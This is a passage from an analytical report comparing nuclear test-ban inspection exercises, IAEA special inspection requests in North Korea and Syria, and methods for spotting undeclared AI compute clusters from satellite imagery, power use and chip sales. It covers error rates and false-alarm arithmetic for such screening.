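Floyd said that an international group had written the scenario and placed physical evidence on the ground, with no nuclear material. Namib Times had reported beforehand that the exercise would use artificially generated data and no radiation or explosives. If the organisers kept to that plan, the exercise was in one respect less realistic than the one in Jordan, which used real explosives and radioactive gas. Laboratory staff can learn to interpret artificial readings, but such readings do not test whether their instruments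 would have detected the gas.

### Equipment the organisation no longer has to borrow

Summers and Bramnik, two members of the CTBTO's inspection staff, compared the three exercises technique by technique in a 2025 conference poster, *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*. They expected 14 of the treaty's 17 techniques to be fully available in Namibia. By their count, the inspectors in Kazakhstan fully used only four and made limited use of five more. They class the argon-37 work there as a demonstration, and including it gives the total of ten techniques found in other accounts.

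The exercise in Jordan looks better, with 15 techniques, but several of them depended on support from member states. These included infrared imaging, radiation surveys, both kinds of gas measurement and active seismic surveys. Borrowing equipment works for an exercise that takes years to plan, but in a real inspection the organisation would have six days to get its team to the border, and the best detector might belong to the accused state or its ally. By 2025 Summers and Bramnik listed all of these techniques except argon measurement as fully available, although the organisation would still hire a contractor to generate the seismic waves for the active surveys.

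The aftershock sensors had also gained telemetry, so they can send their readings to the base by radio. This should save inspectors many hours of driving to remote stations.

Three techniques were not fully ready. Inspectors could collect argon-37, but the equipment to measure it in the field was still under development, so samples had to go to an outside laboratory. Only about 13 percent of the argon would decay during a week's delay. But the team would first have to show that it could not measure the samples on site, and an uncooperative host could dispute that for days. The organisation could record signals for resonance seismometry but could not process them. Drilling existed only as a concept.

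This was the plan a year before the exercise, and what the inspectors used may have differed. No evaluation or statement of the team's findings appears to be out yet, which is not surprising, since the evaluations of the first two exercises took months.

### The three exercises compared

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Former Soviet test site, 1,000 km² | Mountains by the Dead Sea, nearly 1,000 km² | Desert and uranium mines, about 900 km² |
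| Scenario | Arcania prepares a test, and an earthquake strikes | Maridia hides an underground test | A suspected secret test, details not known |
| Trigger evidence | Magnitude 4.05 event, caesium-137, reports of military activity | Magnitude 4 event, xenon-133 at two stations | Not known |
| Days | 23, of which 17 in the field | 30, of which 23 searching | 42 in all |
| Inspectors | 49, with at most 40 in the field | 40 | Not known |
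| Techniques | 10 of 17, many in limited form | 15 of 17, several with borrowed equipment | 14 fully and 3 partly available, as planned |
| Result | No sign of an explosion, several suspicious objects | Xenon and argon at one quarry | No evaluation found |
| Main flaws | No soil samples, invented laboratory results, power cuts and delays | Gas added by the organisers, faulty equipment, too few comparison samples | Artificial data, with no radioactive material |

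The first two exercises are good evidence that the organisation can run an inspection in difficult terrain and continue it when the host is obstructive. The exercise in Jordan also showed that it can launch a team within six days and narrow a huge area to a few places. None of this required a real nuclear explosion, so the exercises tested it fairly.

It is harder to judge whether these skills last. The first two exercises were six years apart, and the third came twelve years after the second. According to Summers and Bramnik, one aim of the Namibia exercise was to check that the organisation had maintained its existing abilities. Open Nuclear Network reports that the four research fellows who compared Kazakhstan and Jordan argue that regular, realistic exercises are essential for readiness. Inspectors who trained in 2014 may have retired by the time of a real request, and with a frozen budget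 a fourth exercise could be a long way off.

### How a rehearsal differs from an inspection

De Silva (2025), an official of Sri Lanka's Geological Survey and Mines Bureau, addresses this gap in a poster from the same conference, *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*. He accepts that an exercise must be partly artificial. The organisers can choose the location, make arrangements in advance that a real team would have to make against strict deadlines, and be flexible about the number of inspectors and assistants. Controllers also introduce "injects", events or information meant to keep the scenario on course. De Silva thinks injects are necessary but partly change what the inspectors focus on. In his view, too many departures from reality could make the gap between exercise and inspection impossible to bridge.

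Namibia had a committee of several ministries in place ten months before the exercise began, and NAMPA's *Namibia to host CTBTO field exercise monitoring event in 2026* (2025) covered a public information session with its chairman. The committee later visited nearby towns to brief residents. The organisers planned test flights, radio trials and courses for Namibian experts, and they negotiated contracts for accommodation, vehicles and aircraft. In a real inspection, the accused government would have no reason to help in this way, and neither side would have time for these preparations.

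Some of the equipment also travelled by sea. No cargo ship could reach Walvis Bay from Europe within the six days the treaty allows, so the exercise in Namibia cannot have tested the launch of an inspection as fully as the one in Jordan did. Some of this equipment may have been tents and generators, which a real team might hire locally, but someone would still have to find them in a few days.

All three hosts volunteered, but Kazakhstan still stopped the inspectors from taking soil samples. Neither Arcania nor Maridia refused the team entry, but a government with something to hide might choose to breach the treaty rather than be found out.

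The choice of sites matters most for judging how good the search was. Summers and Bramnik write that the planners needed several suitable locations, "with adaptations as needed", where inspectors could apply a wide range of techniques. The planners also had to predict the team's movements and prepare injects that would "expedite, disturb or otherwise steer" its work. This makes sense for training, because inspectors learn nothing from a technique that has nothing to detect. But a government hiding a test would want a place where most techniques find nothing and no new road leads to the borehole.

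Inspectors in an exercise also know that colleagues have spent years planting clues, so they have good reason to treat any odd pipe as one of them. A real team must allow for the possibility that the pipe is irrelevant and that there was no test.

Of the two exercises with known results, only the one in Jordan had an explosion to find. One success in one attempt is little evidence of how often inspectors would succeed, because even a team that found the right place only half the time would have had an even chance of doing so in Jordan. A better estimate would require many smaller searches, some of them over ground where nobody had hidden anything, with no help for the inspectors from the controllers. Such trials would also show how often a team wrongly concludes that it has found a test site. They would impress visitors less than a large exercise, which matters to the CTBTO because it also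 has to persuade states to ratify the treaty. It expected about 80 ambassadors, diplomats and officials to attend the exercise in Namibia.

The lack of drilling is the largest technical gap, since a sample from deep underground may be the only proof of a nuclear test when the rock traps all the gas. Drilling is expensive, and without a real test there would be nothing radioactive at the bottom of the hole. A cheaper exercise could still check whether inspectors can pick the right spot to drill and get a rig there within the treaty's time limits.

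### A vote that the script supplied

The Executive Council's approval was part of the script in 2008, as it was in 2014. Arms Control Today reports only that Fiducia's request "was granted", after which inspectors from 22 countries began to gather in Vienna. For Namibia, Floyd described people playing the inspectors, the accused state and the requesting states, but he mentioned no one playing the Council, so the organisers probably assumed its approval again.

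The scriptwriters for the Kazakhstan and Jordan exercises assumed that the inspection would be approved, and no more than six days after the event. In Jordan, a third of the remaining xenon-133 would have decayed during three more days of debate. The scriptwriters also chose how long the government waited before requesting an inspection. A real government might spend weeks checking its data, consulting allies and deciding whether it wanted a public dispute.

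A field exercise is the wrong place to test this, because the vote takes place before the inspectors travel. Diplomats could rehearse the vote in a tabletop exercise instead. The organisers could give them an ambiguous seismic signal on a Friday night and the accused state's reply three days later, and see whether 51 governments could study both and send instructions in time. This would probably reveal practical problems, such as ministries with no one on duty who understands seismic data. It would reveal much less about politics, since a diplomat who votes for an inspection in an exercise does not risk a trade deal or an alliance.

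None of the four fellows' recommendations, as Open Nuclear Network lists them, deals with the Council, which is understandable in a paper about field exercises. But if 22 Council members withheld their votes, there would be no inspection, however well the team could search.

Better inspectors might win some of those votes, since a government has more reason to risk a quarrel over an inspection if it expects a clear result. Taking part in an exercise probably helps too, but some regions take part far more than others. In the provisional plan for Namibia, 25 percent of the participants came from North America and Western Europe and 5 percent, or about a dozen people, from Latin America and the Caribbean, although the two regions have ten and nine seats on the Council respectively. A Latin American member would be less likely to have an expert at home who had seen an inspection and could advise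 on the evidence.

When Floyd confirmed Namibia as host, he made the stronger claim that an inspection gives a clear, shared account of the facts, "removing any chance of doubt or misinterpretation". The rehearsals do not support this, since Maridia signed the list of findings and still denied carrying out a test. The Council would then have had to decide what the findings meant, and no exercise is known to have tested that decision.

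## Inspections sought on satellite evidence in North Korea and Syria

No state has yet been able to request an inspection under the test-ban treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has twice asked to see sites that satellites had photographed. The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. In 1993 it demanded access to two suspected waste stores in North Korea, which refused. In 2008 it asked to see a building in Syria that Israel had bombed. Syria allowed one visit and then kept the inspectors away for years.

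### The IAEA's special inspection

Each state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. Before 1991, inspectors did not look for undeclared material away from declared facilities. After Iraq's secret programme came to light, the IAEA's member states reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure that a state was not hiding material elsewhere, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

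A special inspection goes beyond the IAEA's routine visits. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) quotes the rules from North Korea's agreement. The IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers the information a state has provided, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to do its job. No other government has to accuse the state, and the evidence need not point to a violation.

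The Director General, who heads the IAEA's staff, makes the request. No vote is needed first, unlike under the test-ban treaty. The state must consult with the agency at once, but inspectors can visit additional places only if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the Director General can turn to the 35-member Board of Governors, which can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If that fails, the Board can report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

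According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the Board decided after the Iraqi discoveries that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", and some people concluded that they would never be needed.

### Yongbyon, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990, at a plant at its Yongbyon nuclear research centre. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste. Both should have carried matching traces of how long the fuel had spent in the reactor, but by July inspectors had found that the samples matched neither each other nor North Korea's account of the fuel. The IAEA could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium, and could not say whether the amount was grams or kilograms, when a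 bomb needs only a few kilograms.

The missing waste could have settled the question. Hans Blix, the Director General, said in a statement published by the IAEA that separating larger quantities of plutonium could leave many thousands of cubic metres of waste, which would need suitable stores. The agency suspected that two places at Yongbyon were such stores.

In September 1992 North Korea let officials briefly visit one of the two sites, a building under military control. They saw a single storey, but the IAEA later received information indicating another level below ground. The second site was across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to the inspectors. Blix said the site had been "covered and landscaped" that autumn.

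The IAEA's 1993 report attributes some of its information only to "a third party", which was the United States. Blix's staff showed the American satellite images to the Board in a closed session in February 1993. Satellites can photograph a building's lower floor before anyone covers it with earth and hides it from visitors. But the images could not show what was inside the building or how much plutonium North Korea had made, which required samples from the waste.

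North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA should not use another country's intelligence. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. This was a strong answer because the samples gave the reason to inspect and the images mainly showed where. The agency also said that military sites were not exempt, and offered to discuss arrangements that would protect secrets without weakening the inspection, much as managed access would under the test-ban treaty.

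Blix had first asked for a voluntary visit, relying on an earlier North Korean invitation. He made the formal request almost five months after the September visit. The table's dates up to 1 April come from the IAEA's 1993 report, and the last two come from a history of the agency on a United Nations website.

| Date in 1993 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Blix requests a special inspection of the two sites |
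| 25 February | The Board calls access essential and urgent, and asks for a report within a month |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT, which takes three months' notice |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council |
| 11 May | The Security Council asks North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining |
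| 11 June | North Korea suspends its withdrawal a day before it takes effect, and accepts normal inspections of seven declared sites |

The procedure worked as written, and the Board took the case to the Security Council only 51 days after the formal request, but the inspectors still did not get into the two sites. By the time Blix made his request, one had been landscaped and the other had a hidden floor that North Korea would not discuss. The June 1993 agreement covered only sites that North Korea had itself declared.

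In 1994 North Korea and the United States made a separate deal, the Agreed Framework, under which IAEA inspectors stayed in the country. But the IAEA reported in about 2002 that it still could not confirm the 1992 declaration. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had not been to Yongbyon or anywhere else in the country since April 2009, according to a September 2022 IAEA report quoted by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace.

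### Dair Alzour, 2007 to 2011

In September 2007, Israel bombed a large building near the Euphrates, at a place the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. The IAEA did not hear until April 2008 that the building might have been a nuclear reactor, according to an earlier IAEA report (2010). The United States published its allegations that month, with photographs of what it said was the reactor vessel. The photographs were taken on the ground and showed something no satellite could have seen through the roof.

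Syria removed much of the equipment, demolished the rest of the building and buried it within seven weeks of the bombing, so little was left to inspect when the IAEA made its only visit to the site in this period. That visit was in June 2008, about two months after the agency received the allegation and nine months after the attack. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), Director General Yukiya Amano regretted that nobody had told the agency in time, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

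Inspectors therefore had to reconstruct the building mostly from images. Commercial satellite pictures from 2001 to 2007 showed that it was about the size of the reactor at Yongbyon, allowing for the part below ground. A photograph from a member state supported the claim that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape. The best overhead images were taken just after the bombing, which had exposed the interior. Analysts saw a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and what looked like a pool for spent fuel.

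The plumbing was harder for Syria to explain. Pumps and pipes could carry river water to the building, and another pipe led back to the river downstream, as would be expected for cooling a reactor. Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but it connected the pipes to that plant only when it rebuilt the system after the bombing. Syria also said the building had been a missile facility, which would not need so much water.

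The samples taken in June 2008 linked the building to nuclear activity, which the other evidence did not prove. They contained particles of processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria blamed the uranium on the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and where they were found. The graphite and steel were weaker evidence, since the graphite particles were too small for a purity test and that kind of steel has other uses.

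The inspectors asked to return to the site and to see the debris, the salvaged equipment and three other locations allegedly connected with it. Syria refused, saying the sites were military and not nuclear. The IAEA gave much the same answer as it had given North Korea and offered to protect sensitive information, but Syria still refused.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that it has to draw reasonable inferences from all its information. It could not say what the other three locations were for, where it had no samples and no access.

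In a resolution adopted on 9 June, the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council (IAEA, 2011). The Board also called on Syria to give the agency access to all the information, sites, material and people it needed.

### Why nobody requested a special inspection in Syria

Amano never requested a special inspection in Syria, as Blix had in North Korea in 1993. His public remarks suggest part of the reason. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, he said that Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate and that the agency had enough information to reach a conclusion anyway. This would have made a special inspection unnecessary if the aim was to find Syria in breach.

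There were probably other reasons. North Korea had answered the last such request by announcing that it would leave the NPT, and a second failure might have weakened the procedure further. Syria had also had three years to clean up.

Syria could claim that it had no duty to show inspectors the military sites. The argument for a formal request, backed by the Board, was that it would have tested that claim and clarified the legal status of Syria's refusal. The request would also have covered the three locations about which the IAEA knew almost nothing. One of them might have been worth a visit even in 2011, since the agency later found traces there. Bashar al-Assad's government would probably have refused, but the agency gave up a chance to obtain a formal refusal.

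### What inspectors have found since 2024

In 2024, sixteen years after first asking, the IAEA took samples at the three other locations. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), one of them had many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel. Assad fell in December 2024. *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised unrestricted access to the sites.

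Excavation at Dair Alzour then uncovered the cooling system, almost nineteen years after the bombing. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said the system was consistent with a nuclear reactor (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The agency also identified the plant that had made the fuel and a place where Syria had stored it. *El OIEA encuentra "varias toneladas" de uranio natural* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Grossi saw large quantities of graphite connected with the reactor project at another site. Syria had told the agency years earlier that the graphite it tried to buy was for civilian use.

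The largest discovery came from a letter of 17 July 2026, in which Syria told the IAEA about a site the agency had not known was part of the programme. In August, Grossi's team had to tear down walls to reach the material inside. They found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026).

This was probably what American and Israeli officials call Site 99, although Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) notes that the IAEA's report does not name the site. Israel and the United States had been watching Site 99 closely for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), and Israeli officials told reporters that their air force had bombed its entrances in late 2024. If it is the same place, both governments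 knew its location long before inspectors could count the fuel rods.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board closed the Syria case without objection. The IAEA's final report still called the bombed building "very likely" a reactor, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The origin of the uranium is also an open question, the British representative told the Board (Farrey 2026, *Syria*).

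### Images can justify a request but cannot open the door

Satellite images gave the IAEA good grounds to ask for access in both countries. They showed that North Korea was covering up a site and that Syria's account of its water pipes was false. They could not identify nuclear material, so the agency relied on samples for that in both cases. A body with only the images would have had a weaker case, though probably one strong enough to ask questions.

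Evidence of construction also lasts much longer than the gases that test-ban inspectors would look for. Buried pipes at Dair Alzour survived demolition and almost two decades underground. Movable equipment was gone in less than two months, so after a slow request inspectors can still find that there was a building but miss what it was for. The governments with the best images caused much of the delay in Syria, because they did not tell the IAEA until seven months after the bombing.

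Good evidence and a clear legal right were not enough to get the inspectors in. North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Syria stopped answering. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply but passed no resolution on Syria's reactor. Inspectors got full access to the Syrian sites only after a change of government.

The text of the test-ban treaty is stricter, because an inspection would not require the state's consent. That would rule out the argument Syria used about military sites, but a government could still refuse an inspection. It would have to refuse quickly and in public, however, whereas Syria avoided giving a plain answer for three years.

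## Spotting a suspected AI cluster from its power use and construction

In North Korea and Syria, the IAEA could tell from satellite images which buildings to ask about, but not what was inside them. A government that suspected an undeclared AI cluster would face much the same problem. Researchers already track about a hundred large sites by their buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment, mainly to learn how fast the industry is growing. An inspection agreement would involve the harder task of identifying the few sites that should have been declared without accusing the owners of all the others.

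### What shows from outside

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building with more computing in it needs more cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names cooling equipment as a key reason why outsiders can find large sites. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories:

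- cooling units around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top
- a row of backup generators, mostly diesel, along the side
- a substation, which brings in power from the grid.

American substations usually stand in the open on a grey slab, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building that looks like a data centre but has only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise most of these features. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are small enough to show cleared land and new roofs.

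Building a data centre takes 18 to 30 months from concept to start-up, which leaves plenty of time to watch, but the earliest signs are the least specific. In May 2024 a satellite photographed two fenced construction yards and some storage units in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Nothing in the image pointed to a data centre, but five months later the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt one there. The cooling equipment that identifies a data centre usually goes in near the end of construction.

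Images are better at checking a claim. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. An inspection body could check a government's declarations in the same way, at least for structures above ground.

Finding an unknown site is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can do it reliably from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Most of Epoch's finds begin with a news report, a company announcement or a rumour. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centres by accident while looking for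 others nearby. An undeclared cluster would not be announced, so a government would probably need some other lead to know which county to search.

### Paper trails and chip shipments

Electricity companies often know about a large cluster before it is visible in satellite images, because the owner has to ask for the power. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, the local utility published the locations of two substations and said that one would supply 150 megawatts. Satellite images later showed a third substation of about the same size, which suggested another 150 megawatts. The utility confirmed in May 2025 that xAI had asked for that amount.

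The closest case so far to a violation that outsiders detected from above also comes from Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines it was by then allowed. Outsiders could count the turbines because they stand outdoors, but a limit on computing would apply to chips, which are indoors and can't be counted from above.

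American local governments publish many of the permits that Epoch uses. A permit for backup generators often gives their number and size. Some countries publish fewer such records, probably including some of those that other governments would most want to check. Epoch could still draw on company statements and a local government notice, as well as satellite images, for its estimates of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

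Another approach is to count chips as they are sold. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), suggests searching customs records for a surge of AI chips into a region with no declared site for them. Epoch estimates worldwide sales from company accounts and analysts' figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the total had passed 15 million "H100 equivalents" by January 2026, a unit that expresses any chip's computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s.

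Comparing the number of chips sold with the number located gives only a very rough estimate of how many are unaccounted for. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is missing because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and has not tried to map everything, not because it is hidden. With this much uncertainty, the comparison would not reveal a single cluster of 100,000 chips. Such a cluster needs perhaps 130 megawatts for its computers, less than one percent of the 15.1 gigawatts at the 96 sites that Epoch AI had covered by late November.

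### From cooling fans to megawatts

To estimate a site's size, Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. They have compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of products, so they can estimate how much heat each unit removes. The calculation is then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment needs. The division removes the heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

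The method isn't always this accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch could compare its results with other evidence, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value, but Epoch had adjusted the model using those same references, so this range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Overall, Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

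Misreading the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Its analysts noticed that the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A government already suspicious of the owner might have been slower to doubt it.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For the OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, with estimates of each building's total power from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. An analyst with only satellite images of a foreign site might have one source.

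Satellite images can also suggest whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, from the first land clearing in October 2023. Epoch judged that the first building was operating in June 2025 because the fans on its cooling towers showed the coloured smears that moving objects leave in such images. Water vapour above the towers in March 2026 supported this. One part of the campus lacks the cooling capacity that AI computing would need, so Epoch does not count it as an AI site. Ruling out buildings this way would be as useful to an inspection body as finding suspicious ones.

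The table shows four of the largest sites and the one at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power figures for the three biggest. The last column is computing capacity divided by IT power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) | H100 equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
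| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (xAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach a capacity of 2,263 megawatts in 2028 if it is finished as planned. Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

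The differences in the last column make it harder to infer computing from electricity use. By Epoch's estimates, a megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, because Abilene's chips are more efficient. An outside observer who estimated the power exactly but misidentified the chip could make a larger error than one who misjudged the cooling.

### How much power 100,000 chips need

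The calculation can also start from the chips:

total power = number of chips × power per chip × facility overhead

"Power per chip" includes the chip's share of the server around it. The overhead covers cooling and other losses in the building. Epoch normally assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. With 100,000 chips at 1.3 kilowatts, a typical figure for servers with Nvidia's H100, and an overhead of 1.2, the result is

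100,000 × 1.3 kilowatts × 1.2 = 156,000 kilowatts, or 156 megawatts

Colossus is a rough check on this formula. The formula gives 312 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, and its published capacity was 300. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment there ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts.

Newer chips use more power each. Epoch expects a building under construction at Horinger to hold Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The building has room for 100,000, and Epoch assumes it will be about 76 percent full. That would add 135 megawatts of IT power, or nearly 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

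| 100,000 chips | IT power per chip | Overhead | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1.3 kW | 1.2 | 156 MW |
| Less efficient building | 1.3 kW | 1.4 | 182 MW |
| Adding 14 percent for other computing equipment, as Epoch does | 1.48 kW | 1.2 | 178 MW |
| Ascend 950, efficient building | 1.78 kW | 1.2 | 213 MW |
| Ascend 950, less efficient building | 1.78 kW | 1.4 | 249 MW |

The same number of chips can therefore need from 156 to 249 megawatts. Under an agreement that required states to declare every cluster of more than 100,000 chips, analysts might estimate a site at exactly 100,000. Epoch's usual error would put the true number between about 71,000 and 140,000, even if the analysts knew which chip the site used. They would need an estimate of around 140,000 to be roughly 90 percent sure the site was over the limit. Remote detection would miss a state that built slightly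 more than the limit, but would probably catch one that built three times as much.

An agreement that set its trigger in megawatts would also have to lower it regularly to keep catching the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and according to Epoch AI the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At those rates, computing per megawatt at the largest sites grows about 40 percent a year.

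### What else uses this much electricity

A load of 156 megawatts is large but not rare. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 megawatts day and night. A furnace that melts scrap at a big steel mill can draw 100 megawatts or more, though its load jumps up and down with each batch. The largest cryptocurrency mines use hundreds of megawatts.

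Grid data alone might distinguish a steel mill from an AI cluster, since few data centres switch on and off every hour as a mill does. A smelter's steady load is more like a cluster's, but satellite images would show the traffic bringing in raw material and taking out metal. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell from AI clusters, because they are also halls full of chips that run around the clock and need a great deal of cooling.

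Ordinary data centres are more common than any of these, and some store files or run websites. Even a building known to contain AI chips may be used to answer customers' questions rather than to train a new model. The Federation of American Scientists considers systematically telling data centres apart from other industry an unsolved problem, and describes automatic detection as mostly an idea for the future.

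Thermal infrared sensors may help because they can map where a building gives off heat, which should differ between a smelter, a warehouse and a data centre. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite with thermal pixels as small as 3.5 metres, which is probably fine enough for an analyst to see which parts of a building are warm. But a warm roof, like high power use, could belong to many kinds of facility.

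### What the verification studies concluded

Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways of checking an agreement on AI. Five of them, including remote sensing and energy monitoring, need no permission from the suspected state. They thought infrared images particularly promising, and argued that anyone who could measure the energy reaching a data centre could estimate how much computing it did. They warned that such coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. They briefly cited test-ban inspections as a precedent, but for visits to chip factories rather than data centres.

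The paper dates from 2024, before Epoch published its database, and gives no error rates for any of the ten methods. Its warning has proved more accurate than its optimism about energy. Estimates of computing power from electricity use are only as good as the observer's knowledge of the chips, as the difference between Abilene and Horinger shows.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues were more sceptical in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Their working paper, mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They identified six methods that could each verify an agreement on their own, even against a state determined to cheat. Three rely on technology, such as security features in chips and sensors attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews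 with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues count satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, along with open-source research and inspections of suspected sites, because a determined state could get around them. They still include these methods because evading them takes more money and more people, and each extra person might talk. They also consider power readings too coarse to check most rules. The readings might distinguish training a model from running one, but not one kind of training from another.

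Both studies agree that small or dispersed clusters are harder to see than a single large one. The ranking by Baker and colleagues seems right for an agreement that had to work without inspections, but their three technical methods still needed a lot of research when they wrote, whereas satellites and grid data are available now. A method that only has to help choose which sites to ask about can be useful even if it is sometimes easy to fool, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

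### How many alerts would be real

Nobody seems to have measured how often remote detection would flag an innocent site. The example below uses invented figures to show why the false-alarm rate matters.

Suppose there are 2,000 large sites in the world that use enough electricity to hold a cluster, and two of them are violations. Remote screening flags 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent sites, which would be a very good performance by the standards of the estimates above. It should then produce

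- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real alerts
- 1,998 × 0.02 = about 40 false alarms.

That makes about 42 alerts, of which fewer than two are real. The method correctly clears 98 percent of innocent sites, but an alert has only a 4 percent chance of being a violation because innocent sites outnumber violations by 999 to one. Catching every violation would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 4.3 to 4.8 percent. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to about 8 percent.

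No inspection body could send a team to 42 sites with those odds. The CTBTO has held only three full field exercises in eighteen years. The accused governments would also stop taking alerts seriously, and members of any council voting on inspections would have good reason to abstain.

The inspecting body could rule out many false alarms by asking questions before it inspects, as the test-ban treaty encourages states to do. For example, the answers might clear up 95 percent of the false alarms but leave 90 percent of the real cases suspicious, because those violators could not give a convincing explanation.

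| Stage | Violations left | Innocent sites left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large sites | 2 | 1,998 | 0.1% |
| After remote screening | 1.8 | 40 | 4% |
| After clarification | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |

Fewer than four cases remain, and nearly half are real, so an inspection looks reasonable. However, the two steps together catch 81 percent of violations instead of 90.

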